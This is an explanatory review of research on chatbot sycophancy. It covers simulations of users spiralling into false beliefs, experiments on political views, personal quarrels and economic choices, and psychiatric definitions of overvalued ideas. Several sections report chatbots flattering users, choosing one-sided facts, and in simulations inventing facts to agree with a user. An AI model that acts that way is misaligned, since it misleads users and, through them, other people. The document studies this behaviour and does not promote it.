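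1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure of something, she states it 70% of the time and the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The bot privately observes some facts about the world, two of them in Konigsberg's version. As in the example of the lunches, each fact has a probability of 3/5 under one possibility and 2/5 under the other.
3. The bot reports one fact. In a fixed share of rounds, the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever report will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the fact. In the other rounds, it picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully.
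4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. A naive user does this as though the bot always picked at random.

Konigsberg simulated 5,000 conversations of 50 rounds at each sycophancy rate and counted how many naive users became at least 99% sure of the false possibility. Almost none did when the bot was impartial. At a sycophancy rate of 80%, 44.5% did, close to what Chandra and colleagues had found. When every reply was sycophantic, 50.6% did.

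The figure levels off at about half because a fully sycophantic bot supports whichever opinion the user voices, true or false. The user begins undecided, so she is equally likely to voice either one. The bot's support makes her more likely to voice the same opinion again, so an early lead for either opinion usually grows. The other half of the users become just as certain of the truth, with no better grounds, so a user's confidence doesn't show whether she is right.

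Chandra and colleagues then restricted the bot to true statements. Naive users fell into delusional spirals less often, but the risk still increased with the sycophancy rate, and the increase was detectable even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. The lunch example shows how this can happen. If the worker's colleagues are not excluding him, a fact picked at random has a 40% chance of supporting his suspicion. If the bot can choose between two facts, the chance that at least one supports his suspicion is 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). He will therefore hear more evidence for his suspicion than against it, although most of the facts count against it and everything the bot tells him is true.

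### What happens when the user suspects the bot

A user who understands how the bot chooses facts can correct for much of this. Suppose the worker knows that it always picks a supporting fact if it has one. It will have one 84% of the time if his colleagues are excluding him and 64% of the time if they are not, so a supporting reply should multiply his odds by only 1.3. A reply that contradicts him is stronger evidence, because it shows that both facts went against him, and it should divide his odds by 2.25.

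In practice, users do not know how sycophantic a chatbot is. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated informed users who begin by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then infer both the bot's rate and the truth from its replies. These users fell into delusional spirals much less often than naive ones. They were most at risk when between 10% and 50% of the bot's replies were sycophantic, and at those rates they still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. From about 60% upwards the risk declined, because the constant agreement revealed the bot's sycophancy. Informed users did worse against a sycophantic bot that kept to true statements than against one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a bot that selects among real facts gives users fewer signs of its sycophancy.

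Konigsberg found that fewer than 0.2% of informed users became deluded at any sycophancy rate. But that simulation had at most 1,500 conversations with informed users at each rate, so 0.2% is at most three users. A sample that small could easily miss the small increases that Chandra and colleagues detected with 10,000 conversations. Both simulations suggest that suspicion offers strong protection in this setting.

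Few people would call the naive user ideally rational. She follows Bayes' rule, but she never revises her false belief about the bot, however often it agrees with her. The informed user is a fairer test of the claim that even an ideally rational user is vulnerable, and she is seldom fooled. Chandra and colleagues answer that small risks matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. This is a good reason to care about rare outcomes, but the simulated rates are still not estimates for real users, because they depend on settings that the researchers chose.

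Suspicion of the bot also does little to protect the people a user talks to, which the delusion rate does not measure. Konigsberg had each simulated user then talk for ten rounds with someone who trusted her. At a sycophancy rate of 80%, this second person's belief in the truth ended up almost ten percentage points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial bot, and the loss was nearly the same whether the user was informed or naive. Konigsberg describes this as contagion, in which informed users pass on a quiet bias, but much of the loss may be missing knowledge. An informed user who cannot trust her bot avoids a false belief, but her belief in the truth stays close to 50% and she still lacks the facts the bot left out. She therefore has little to tell anyone, whereas an impartial bot would have taught her the answer.

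### How well the assumptions fit real conversations

Real users probably fall somewhere between the naive and the informed. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle attempts to persuade them, also summarises recent research suggesting that people weigh advice much as they should under a Bayesian model, by reasoning about what the adviser is thinking. But they can fail to notice when a speaker has anticipated how they will interpret a remark and exploits this. A user might well discount a chatbot's praise and never wonder why all five of its facts supported the same conclusion.

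In the models, each reply also counts as new, independent evidence, but chatbots often repeat themselves. If a chatbot mentions the same lunch four times in different words and the worker counts it each time, his confidence will rise from 50% to 84%, when the lunch justifies only 60%. He would need twelve separate facts to justify 99%, and so far he has three. Counting repetitions as new evidence is a reasoning error, so he is no longer the perfect reasoner of the models. But it isn't confirmation bias unless he does it only with facts that support his belief.

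A more serious problem is that the simulated bot receives new facts about the world in every round. A real chatbot can come close to this on coffee or fasting, where it can draw on many studies the user has never read. But it has never seen the worker's office, so what it says about his colleagues comes from his own account, general knowledge about workplaces and guesswork. An ideal reasoner would learn very little from hearing his own account again. The rational explanation is therefore strongest for questions on which the chatbot has more information than the user. To explain how a private suspicion is reinforced, it needs the user to mistake the chatbot's guesses for information, and the models do not explain why he would.

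Twelve supporting facts in a row is also an extreme case. In the conversations Conlon and Schwardmann studied, 62% of the considerations an ordinary chatbot raised supported the way the user was already leaning. If all considerations were equally strong and users took them at face value, fifty at that ratio (31 for and 19 against) would have the same effect as twelve unopposed ones. Those conversations lasted about three minutes, and the chatbot did not make participants' choices more extreme, perhaps in part because participants allowed for its slant. A user who returns to the same subject every evening might reach fifty considerations within weeks, though many would be repeats.

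Finally, the simulated users get information only from the bot. In ordinary life, people also come across evidence that could correct them, but weak evidence may work slowly. If the worker's suspicion is false, each fair piece of evidence has a 60% chance of counting against it and a 40% chance of supporting it. On average, it takes five fair pieces to cancel one item that the chatbot picked to please him, and sixty to cancel twelve. One strong piece of evidence, such as a frank talk with the colleague who books the table, could cancel them much faster.

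He has to look for that evidence, however, and he may see no need to while the chatbot agrees with him. In Cheng and Reshidi's mathematical model of this problem, a company wants its AI to seem as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises, and the user sometimes checks an answer against the truth. If she checks every answer equally often, the company does best to exaggerate how far its answers depart from what she expected, because a very reliable AI would have reason to depart further. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, some of the answers that serve the company best move towards what she already believes, since she is less likely to check those. Outside sources then help her least when the AI agrees with her.

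Cheng and Reshidi point out that checking only surprising answers can be rational for someone who takes the blame for an error only when the AI's answer led her to depart from her usual course. Their theorems about an imagined company show that adding outside sources to a model won't necessarily protect a rational user, but they don't establish how often people check chatbots or which answers they check.

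### Telling selection apart from bias

Even an unbiased user will become more confident after hearing mainly supporting facts, so rising confidence alone does not show that a user is biased. It also does not show that the chatbot was responsible. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that, in cases of delusion, the user's beliefs might have developed in much the same way without the chatbot's replies.

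Someone who reads evidence with a bias would give unequal weight to equally strong facts. If the worker, at 60%, hears one fact that supports his suspicion and an equally strong one against it, the two cancel out under Bayes' rule and he should stay at 60%. If he multiplies his odds by 1.5 for the supporting fact but divides them by only 1.2 for the opposing one, he ends at 65%. Researchers could test for this by asking people with no opinion on a subject to judge how strong each fact is, then presenting the facts to believers and doubters. They would also have to tell everyone that the facts were a fair sample, because otherwise a participant who gave less weight to one of them might only be allowing for a slanted selection.

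Another approach is to change the evidence but not the users. People would ask a chatbot their own questions and randomly receive either its usual replies or replies that cover both sides fairly. If users become too sure only because the evidence is selective, those who receive the fair replies should become no surer than the evidence warrants. Leung and Urminsky came close to this when they showed everyone the same balanced results about caffeine, but they assigned the search phrases, so they could not test how people with strong views of their own would read the results.

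Even if a stranger who read the worker's transcripts became as sure as he was, the worker's questions might still have been biased, because the stranger saw only the answers to questions the worker chose. To test this, someone with no view of the matter would have to give the same chatbot the same facts about the office and ask what they mean. If the answer is balanced, the worker's questions were part of the reason his transcripts were one-sided.

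## Experiments on beliefs and choices after talking to an agreeable chatbot

Researchers can test how an agreeable chatbot affects people's beliefs by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing the groups afterwards. The groups start out alike on average, so a difference at the end comes from the conversations and not from the kind of person who seeks out agreement. The main experiments appear to contradict each other. In some, people held more extreme political attitudes, or were more convinced that they were right in a quarrel, after talking to an agreeable chatbot. In another, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to one.

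### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly to GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. One group talked to the default chatbot, a second to a version instructed to validate their views, and a third to a version instructed to question them. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

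Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group, and Rathje and colleagues found that it also lowered certainty. These changes are small, roughly the difference between rating one's support at 80 and at 83 out of 100. But they followed a single short conversation on subjects most Americans have heard argued many times. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

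The chatbot instructed to validate people's views made those views more extreme, and the one instructed to challenge them made them less extreme by a similar amount. This is only weak evidence against confirmation bias. If people accepted facts that suited them and resisted the others, the validating chatbot should have moved them considerably further than the challenging one. But a person who already rates her support at 95 has little room to become more extreme and plenty of room to become less so, which could hide such a bias.

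The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), tested which part of the conversations changed attitudes. The chatbots either validated people's views or disagreed with them, and did so with or without facts. People came away with more extreme attitudes from the validating chatbot than from the disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts drove the effect on attitudes, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

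This result fits the explanation that doesn't assume users are biased. A supporter of gun control gets new but selective evidence when a chatbot lists four studies of background checks that all support her view, but not when it tells her that her feelings are understandable. The experiment could not detect whether users also accepted such evidence too easily because they liked it.

They also found that people rated themselves as further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a validating chatbot. Selective evidence is a poor explanation for this, because facts about immigration contain no information about how empathetic someone is. It seems more likely that people enjoy being told they are right, and that this pleasure makes them think better of themselves in other ways.

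Participants also considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both chatbots to take a side. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern. It is reasonable to have some doubt about a source that contradicts a well-grounded view, but that doesn't justify overlooking the fact that the agreeable chatbot gave only one side.

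### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues studied a more personal kind of belief, whether one was right in a quarrel. They first measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and their headline figure was 49% more often than humans. On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, with an average of 48 points. The models' average was therefore about 87%, more than double the human rate, rather than the 58% or so that "49% more often" might suggest.

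The other two parts of the test used harder cases. The models endorsed the user's action in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong, and in 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The headline figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is about 49. All these rates exclude replies that took no clear side. On the everyday requests, a typical model took a side in only about 900 of 3,027 replies, so the endorsement rate of nearly nine in ten applies only to those replies, not to everything people asked about.

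Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

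People who received agreement rated themselves more in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined quarrels and by 0.49 points in the real ones. A warmer tone made no significant difference to either rating. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

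The experiments compare agreement with criticism, not with a neutral reply or no reply. The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to be critical, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* explains. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the groups came from agreement and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. For example, a man who asks whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding, and is told that there are several ways of looking at it, may well conclude that the chatbot thinks he did nothing wrong.

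Confirmation bias is probably not needed to explain these results. The effects were largest when participants imagined a stranger's quarrel, about which they had no earlier belief to confirm. If commitment to an existing view were driving the effects, they should have been larger in the real quarrels. The comparison is rough, because participants read a prepared reply about the imagined quarrels but had a conversation about the real ones. People who have had months to make up their minds may also be harder to move in either direction. The content of the replies suggests a simpler explanation. The agreeing replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so even a fair-minded reader who relied on them would have judged the quarrel mostly from one side.

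### Choices compared with deciding alone

Unlike the quarrel experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann's study included a comparison in which people made a decision with no conversation beforehand. They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions drawn at random from thirty that economists and other social scientists commonly study. In one, the participant has $3 and chooses how much to send to a stranger. The stranger receives double that amount, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the money is lost. In others, participants invest money, work out a tax bill or forecast a company's earnings.

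Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or a substantial amount. On some tasks, they then decided straight away. On others, they first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot that the researchers had designed to resemble ChatGPT, or to a version that was also instructed to help them feel confident in that leaning. Every participant did some tasks under each of the three conditions.

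The ordinary version was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when the participant leaned towards the option it supported than when she leaned the other way. Users' own questions can explain only a small part of this slant. The researchers had written a standard opening message for each task, giving the facts and the participant's leaning, and the chatbot's first reply to that message already showed a difference of 23 points. In this experiment, a user could receive one-sided evidence just by mentioning her leaning, without searching for it in a biased way.

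When participants decided alone, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices vary). After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth, and both groups had moved towards the middle by similar amounts. Ten of the thirty tasks showed at least marginal evidence of convergence. Only one task, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed marginal evidence that people had moved apart, and chance alone would produce one or two such results in thirty.

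Part of the 0.22 convergence may come from how the researchers measured choices. Three of the tasks offer only two options, so participants can switch but can't become more extreme, and even random switching will bring the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced choices on those tasks with participants' certainty about which option was better, overall convergence fell to 0.13. They argue that random changes can't explain the rest, because most choices on the other tasks were far from the ends of the scale and the conversations made people more accurate where there was a right answer.

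Participants also felt more confident that they had chosen well. This was not reinforcement, because their choice had often changed. Someone who planned to send $2.50 but settles on $1.80 and feels surer of it has gained confidence in a different decision. The researchers separately asked how sure people were that the right answer was above or below a fixed threshold, such as $1.50. The conversations did not push the two groups further apart on that question.

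Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. Only 10% predicted a convergence as large as the one that occurred. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them think more about the danger.

The extra instruction made the chatbot more sycophantic, raising the share of considerations on the participant's side from 62% to 77%, and the convergence almost disappeared. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than when people decided alone, which could easily be chance. Across all the tasks, every extra ten percentage points of supporting considerations went with a gap about 0.11 standard deviations wider. If that trend stayed linear, a chatbot would start to push people apart once a little over 80% of the considerations it raised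 supported their side. This is a guess, because it goes beyond the range of most of the data, but it suggests that ordinary chatbots were some way from that point on these tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 102 other models, and all of them were less slanted than the version with the extra instruction.

Their explanation is that people learn from the advice and allow for its slant. Suppose a woman knows from experience that about six in ten of the points a chatbot makes usually favour the side she is leaning towards. If she hears six, she learns nothing about whether her idea is good. Eight would suggest that it is better than most of her ideas, and four that it is worse. She reacts to the chatbot's replies, but their usual slant doesn't mislead her on average, because she compares each reply with what she expected and not with an even split. This also explains how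 a more sycophantic chatbot can do damage. If it gives her eight points where an ordinary one would have given six, she takes the extra two as good news about her idea.

Conlon and Schwardmann have some evidence that users discount a chatbot's slant. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as one would expect if they had learned how much to discount. The ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, so people did learn from it. Neither finding shows discounting directly. Frequent users may simply get more out of a chatbot. When a chatbot works out a tax bill, both groups move towards the same number whether or not they allow for its slant. Having a correct answer to move towards can't be the whole explanation for the convergence, though, because convergence did not differ significantly between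 tasks with a correct answer and tasks without one.

They found little support for other explanations. People who talked for longer did not converge more, which counts against the idea that they converged because they had more time to think. Praise did not seem to make criticism easier to accept. Supporting and opposing considerations were associated with people's choices about equally strongly, in opposite directions. The association was slightly stronger for supporting considerations, but that difference may be chance (p = 0.09), and a strong confirmation bias in reading the advice should have produced a clear difference. These last results are correlations within the conversations, so they are less certain than the convergence itself.

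### Why the experiments disagree

The political experiments and the decision experiment conflict less than they seem to. The chatbots that made political attitudes more extreme had been instructed to validate them, and when Rathje and colleagues used GPT-4o without such instructions, it had no significant effect. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found no harm from an ordinary chatbot and a worse result from one instructed to agree. A chatbot told to validate a view on gun control may well give facts on only one side, which would put it beyond the point where, on the straight-line estimate, people start to move apart. In both experiments, what the chatbot told people mattered more than how much it flattered them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, the share of supporting considerations predicted choices better than flattery did.

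In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do, so the strength of its instructions does not explain the results on quarrels. The effect was still large, with a gap of 1.04 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations when estimated from their confidence interval. The extra instruction in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved the average participant by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

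Much of that difference probably comes from the critical chatbot. In the political experiments, the challenging chatbot lowered extremity almost as much as the validating one raised it. Without the group that talked about pets, Rathje and colleagues would have found a gap of nearly five points between the two chatbots without knowing that almost half of it came from the challenge. If the quarrels work in the same way, agreement accounts for only part of the 1.04 points. Researchers can include a neutral chatbot, despite the difficulty Cheng and colleagues had. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the researchers used one and checked with participants that it came across as intended.

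The experiments also measure different things, though this is unlikely to be the main difference between them. Moving a slider towards "strongly agree" has no financial consequences, and people may do it to show which side they are on. In 24 of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks, real money was at stake, which gives people a reason to listen to an objection. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that convergence depended on whether a task was moral or financial, and the letters Cheng and colleagues collected were closer to real behaviour than ratings are.

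How firmly people held their views may matter more. A participant who leans towards sending $2 to a stranger formed that view a minute ago and loses nothing by changing it. People have often held their views on abortion for years, and their friends may share them. Such views should be harder to move in either direction, which fits the small effects in the political experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm beliefs tied to a person's identity, but their experiment cannot show whether it does.

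Another difference is how much information the chatbot has. It can explain how a tax schedule works or what a typical investor earns, which is useful to people leaning either way. But it has only the user's account of a quarrel or of the worker's office, so it can offer little except agreement unless it asks how the other person might see things. An ordinary chatbot might improve the worker's choice of pension and still worsen his judgement of his colleagues.

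To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask people about a real quarrel, then randomly assign them to talk to an ordinary chatbot, a neutral one, a critical one or none. People would need to rate how convinced they were of their view before and after the conversation. If the ordinary chatbot left them more convinced than no conversation did, the convergence on economic decisions would not extend to quarrels.

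### Whether people want ever more agreement

Users may encourage sycophancy by favoring chatbots that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser. In the political experiments, people consistently chose validating chatbots over disagreeable ones. Both results show that people prefer agreement to opposition, but not that they would prefer a chatbot more agreeable than the one they already have.

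*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The ordinary version had no special instructions, the third was mildly sycophantic, and the fourth, strongly sycophantic, was instructed to agree even at the expense of the facts. The researchers first tested each version with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

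Two hundred people then each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions of the chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than the others, and about half a point lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

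Another experiment found a similar pattern. Lee (2026) describes in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* how Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, while those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote more. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, so instructions to validate seem to have added little that users valued.

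Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the more sycophantic version of the chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that users always want more sycophancy. Participants' preference for GPT-5.2 over the older model, GPT-4o, was stronger. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their chatbots close to the level of agreement users like best. They also found no trend towards greater sycophancy in models released since 2024.

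These results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in one set of tasks and approval in another, so participants never had to choose between an accurate answer and a pleasant one. The objective version may also have seemed colder, since its instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

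Naveed and Fain also measured how people's opinions changed after the policy discussions. Participants changed their rating in about 37% of discussions, and this proportion hardly varied between versions. Their confidence rose by 0.38 points on average, again with no significant difference between versions. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so the rise might come from thinking about the topic for a few minutes or from answering the same question twice. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the evidence for a difference among the four versions became borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Confirmation bias isn't needed to explain why some people become less sure after hearing objections. With about fifty people per version, the study could also easily have missed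 effects of the size that Rathje and colleagues found.

Users don't always notice sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often described agreeing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the experiments on imagined quarrels, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. People who don't notice the bias may be more easily swayed by it, or people may call a reply objective because they find it convincing.

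These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that users allow for the slant. People may have learned to take a chatbot's encouragement lightly without thinking of it as bias. Or they may discount it when deciding how to invest $3 but not when the subject is their own conduct. Conlon and Schwardmann inferred the discounting from people's choices. A more direct test would be to ask participants, before the conversation, to guess how many of the chatbot's next ten points will be on their side, and then tell half of them the true figure. If people already allow for the slant, their guesses should be about right and the information should not change their decisions.

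## What an overvalued idea is and why it might invite agreement

Most people in these experiments discussed a subject the researchers had chosen, and probably few of them thought much about it the next day. Someone with an overvalued idea, by contrast, returns to one subject constantly, often for years. Psychiatrists have used the term for more than a century without agreeing on a definition, and the different definitions lead to different expectations about how a chatbot's agreement would affect such a person.

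### From Wernicke to the current manuals

*Extreme Overvalued Belief and the Legacy of Carl Wernicke* (Rahman, Meloy and Bauer, 2019) traces the term "overvalued idea" to an 1892 paper by Wernicke, a German neuropsychiatrist. In a later textbook, Wernicke described it as a solitary abnormal belief that dominates a person's actions to a morbid degree. *When Is a Delusion Not a Delusion?* (McKenna, 2017) retells Wernicke's first case, a man of 61 who had once broken off an engagement on learning that the woman's father was in financial trouble. The man believed that an acquaintance had called him a scoundrel for it and was turning other people against him. He spent four years in hospital with no other sign of mental illness, and did not want to leave because he expected the harassment to start again.

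Wernicke thought that a strongly emotional experience gives an overvalued idea its weight. Other ideas normally balance such an idea and weaken it over time, but in these patients they fail to. The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers held that an overvalued idea grows understandably out of a person's personality and experience, whereas a delusion arises in a way nobody can understand from the person's history. Jaspers saw no basic psychological difference between an overvalued idea and the passionate political or religious convictions of healthy people.

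McKenna (1984), in *Disorders with Overvalued Ideas*, revived the concept after interviewing a man who was convinced that his wife was unfaithful but had no other symptoms. He defined an overvalued idea as "a solitary, abnormal belief that is neither delusional nor obsessional in nature", which preoccupies the sufferer enough to dominate his life. In 2002, the psychiatrist David Veale shifted the emphasis to values. According to Gadsby's *Delusions in Anorexia Nervosa*, Veale set three conditions: the belief concerns a value rather than a fact, the value has become dominant and idealised, and the person identifies with it excessively. For example, a man may think his nose is too big, but the thought won't take over his life if he cares little about his appearance.

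The American diagnostic manual, the DSM, has used the term differently since 1980, for any "unreasonable and sustained belief that is maintained with less than delusional intensity", meaning that the person can acknowledge it may not be true. The 2013 edition, DSM-5, also requires that others in the person's culture or subculture do not share the belief. *Overvalued Ideas* (Dork, Dimenstein and colleagues, 2026) says the manual has no formal definition, but Gadsby quotes the one above from DSM-5. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, is closer to Wernicke's definition. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICD-11 allows for conventional religious or political content if the belief is intense enough to disrupt the person's life.

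Under the American definition, someone with an overvalued idea still has some doubt, which an agreeable chatbot could remove. Under the European definition, the person may already have no doubt, so a chatbot's agreement would have to affect them in some other way.

### The same suspicion in different forms

The worker who suspects his colleagues of excluding him could hold that belief in several ways. If it is an ordinary conviction, he resents the lunches but thinks about other things at the weekend. If it is an overvalued idea, he spends his evenings thinking about it, because his colleagues' respect matters to him more than almost anything, and he has an answer to every objection. If it is an obsession, the thought comes to him against his will and he tries to get rid of it, usually because he finds it absurd. If it is a delusion, he might suddenly become certain, from the arrangement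 of the cups in the kitchen, that a plan against him is under way.

| | Overvalued idea | Delusion | Obsession | Ordinary strong conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Often very high | Usually very high | Usually low | High |
| Preoccupation | Dominates the person's life | Varies | High but unwanted | Leaves room for other concerns |
| Emotional investment | The person defends it as part of himself | Varies | The person fights the thought | Can be strong |
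| Understandability | Grows out of his history and values | Hard to understand from either | Usually seems senseless even to him | Easy to understand |
| Openness to doubt | He may admit doubt but argues back | Very little | He usually doubts it already | Good evidence can change it |

These features are typical, but each has exceptions. McKenna estimates in a 2017 chapter that around one in ten patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder do not regard their obsessions as irrational. Gadsby notes that some people with delusions admit their belief is strange or even impossible.

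### Comparing overvalued ideas with delusions

In *A Comparison of Delusions and Overvalued Ideas*, Mullen and Linscott (2010) interviewed 24 people with delusions and 27 with overvalued ideas. The two groups were about equally convinced of their beliefs and had similar insight, which counts against the American definition. Delusions were less plausible and more likely to begin abruptly. People with overvalued ideas were more preoccupied, more concerned about how others reacted, and more often able to say what might change their mind. Some of these differences may be circular, because if clinicians sort patients into the two groups partly by plausibility, the delusions will be less plausible. Preoccupation and concern about others' reactions are less obvious grounds for sorting, so those differences are more informative.

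An earlier study, *Delusion, the Overvalued Idea and Religious Beliefs* (Jones and Watson, 1997), compared the beliefs of 20 people with schizophrenia, 20 with anorexia and 20 healthy people with religious beliefs on twelve characteristics. Several characteristics distinguished delusions from overvalued ideas, and both from ordinary religious belief. People with schizophrenia often held their delusions as if they had directly observed them, even when the content suggested an inference, while people with anorexia usually held their beliefs as conclusions. However, all the delusions came from people with schizophrenia and all the overvalued ideas from people with anorexia, so the illnesses themselves may account for the differences.

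The most widely used measure, the Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale, is an interview that scores a belief from 0 to 24. Its six items cover conviction, what the person thinks others believe, how he explains their disagreement, whether he can be talked out of the belief, whether he tries to disprove it, and whether he sees a psychological cause. A belief that scores 13 to 17 counts as an overvalued idea, and one that scores at least 18, with the highest score for conviction, counts as a delusion. Barton, Aouad and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing delusional beliefs from overvalued ideas in Anorexia Nervosa*, used this scale or a similar one with 21 inpatients. They classified ten patients' beliefs as overvalued ideas and five as delusional, and found that the other six had fair or good insight.

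None of the six items measures how much of the day the belief takes up or how much the person cares about it. Someone could therefore score 15 for a belief he rarely thinks about, which would not be an overvalued idea by Wernicke's or Veale's standard. The ten-item Overvalued Ideas Scale has much the same gap. *Changes in insight throughout the natural four-year course of obsessive-compulsive disorder* lists what the scale covers, including the strength, reasonableness and accuracy of the belief and how far other people share it. The paper also treats overvalued ideas as equivalent to poor or absent insight. *The overvalued ideas scale* reports that the scale gave consistent results when 102 patients took it twice, two weeks apart (a correlation of 0.86). This shows that the scale measures something stable, but not that it measures preoccupation.

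Psychiatrists still dispute whether overvalued ideas and delusions are separate kinds of belief or points on a continuum. McKenna insists that an overvalued idea is not something halfway between normal belief and delusion. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler wrote in 1911 of "numerous transitions" between merely unbearable people and deluded litigants, and proposed drawing a line somewhere in the middle. Mullen and Linscott's results make a single continuum of conviction unlikely, but they are consistent with several continuums, such as preoccupation and plausibility. Dork and colleagues favour a similar view. Gadsby doubts that the label adds anything once researchers have described a belief's features. In chatbot conversations, at least, a belief's features matter more than its label, because a reply can add to someone's preoccupation whatever psychiatrists call the belief.

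### Beliefs that a group shares

Rahman and colleagues define an "extreme overvalued belief" as one "shared by others in a person's cultural, religious, or subcultural group". The person has an intense emotional commitment to the belief, often relishes, amplifies and defends it, and may act violently in its service. The belief grows "more dominant over time, more refined, and more resistant to challenge". They distinguish it from both an obsession and a delusion.

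Their main example is Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. One team of psychiatrists diagnosed him with schizophrenia, but the court accepted a second team's finding that he was legally responsible, and held that he shared his extremist beliefs with other right-wing groups. A delusion can excuse a defendant, but a shared ideology normally cannot.

It is unclear how widely a belief must be shared for the term to apply. Rahman and colleagues also apply it to John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan to win the love of the actress Jodie Foster, reasoning that many people feel passionately about celebrities. By that standard, almost any belief would count as shared. Kristinsdottir and colleagues report criticism that the definition is too broad and that clinicians can apply it only after a crime. But they also cite preliminary evidence that forensic psychiatrists can tell the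 three types apart when given clear definitions.

A chatbot complicates the criterion further. If it agrees that the worker's colleagues are plotting against him, he may feel that someone else shares his view, even though the chatbot got that view from him.

### Hard cases

A person with anorexia may believe both that she is not thin and that her worth depends on being thin. Gadsby argues that these beliefs should be considered separately. The first looks more like a delusion. It is a factual claim that scales and clothes sizes contradict, and some patients dismiss this evidence by saying that the scales are broken or their bones are unusually light. The second concerns a value and fits Veale's definition of an overvalued idea well. A chatbot that corrected her about her weight might not change the second belief.

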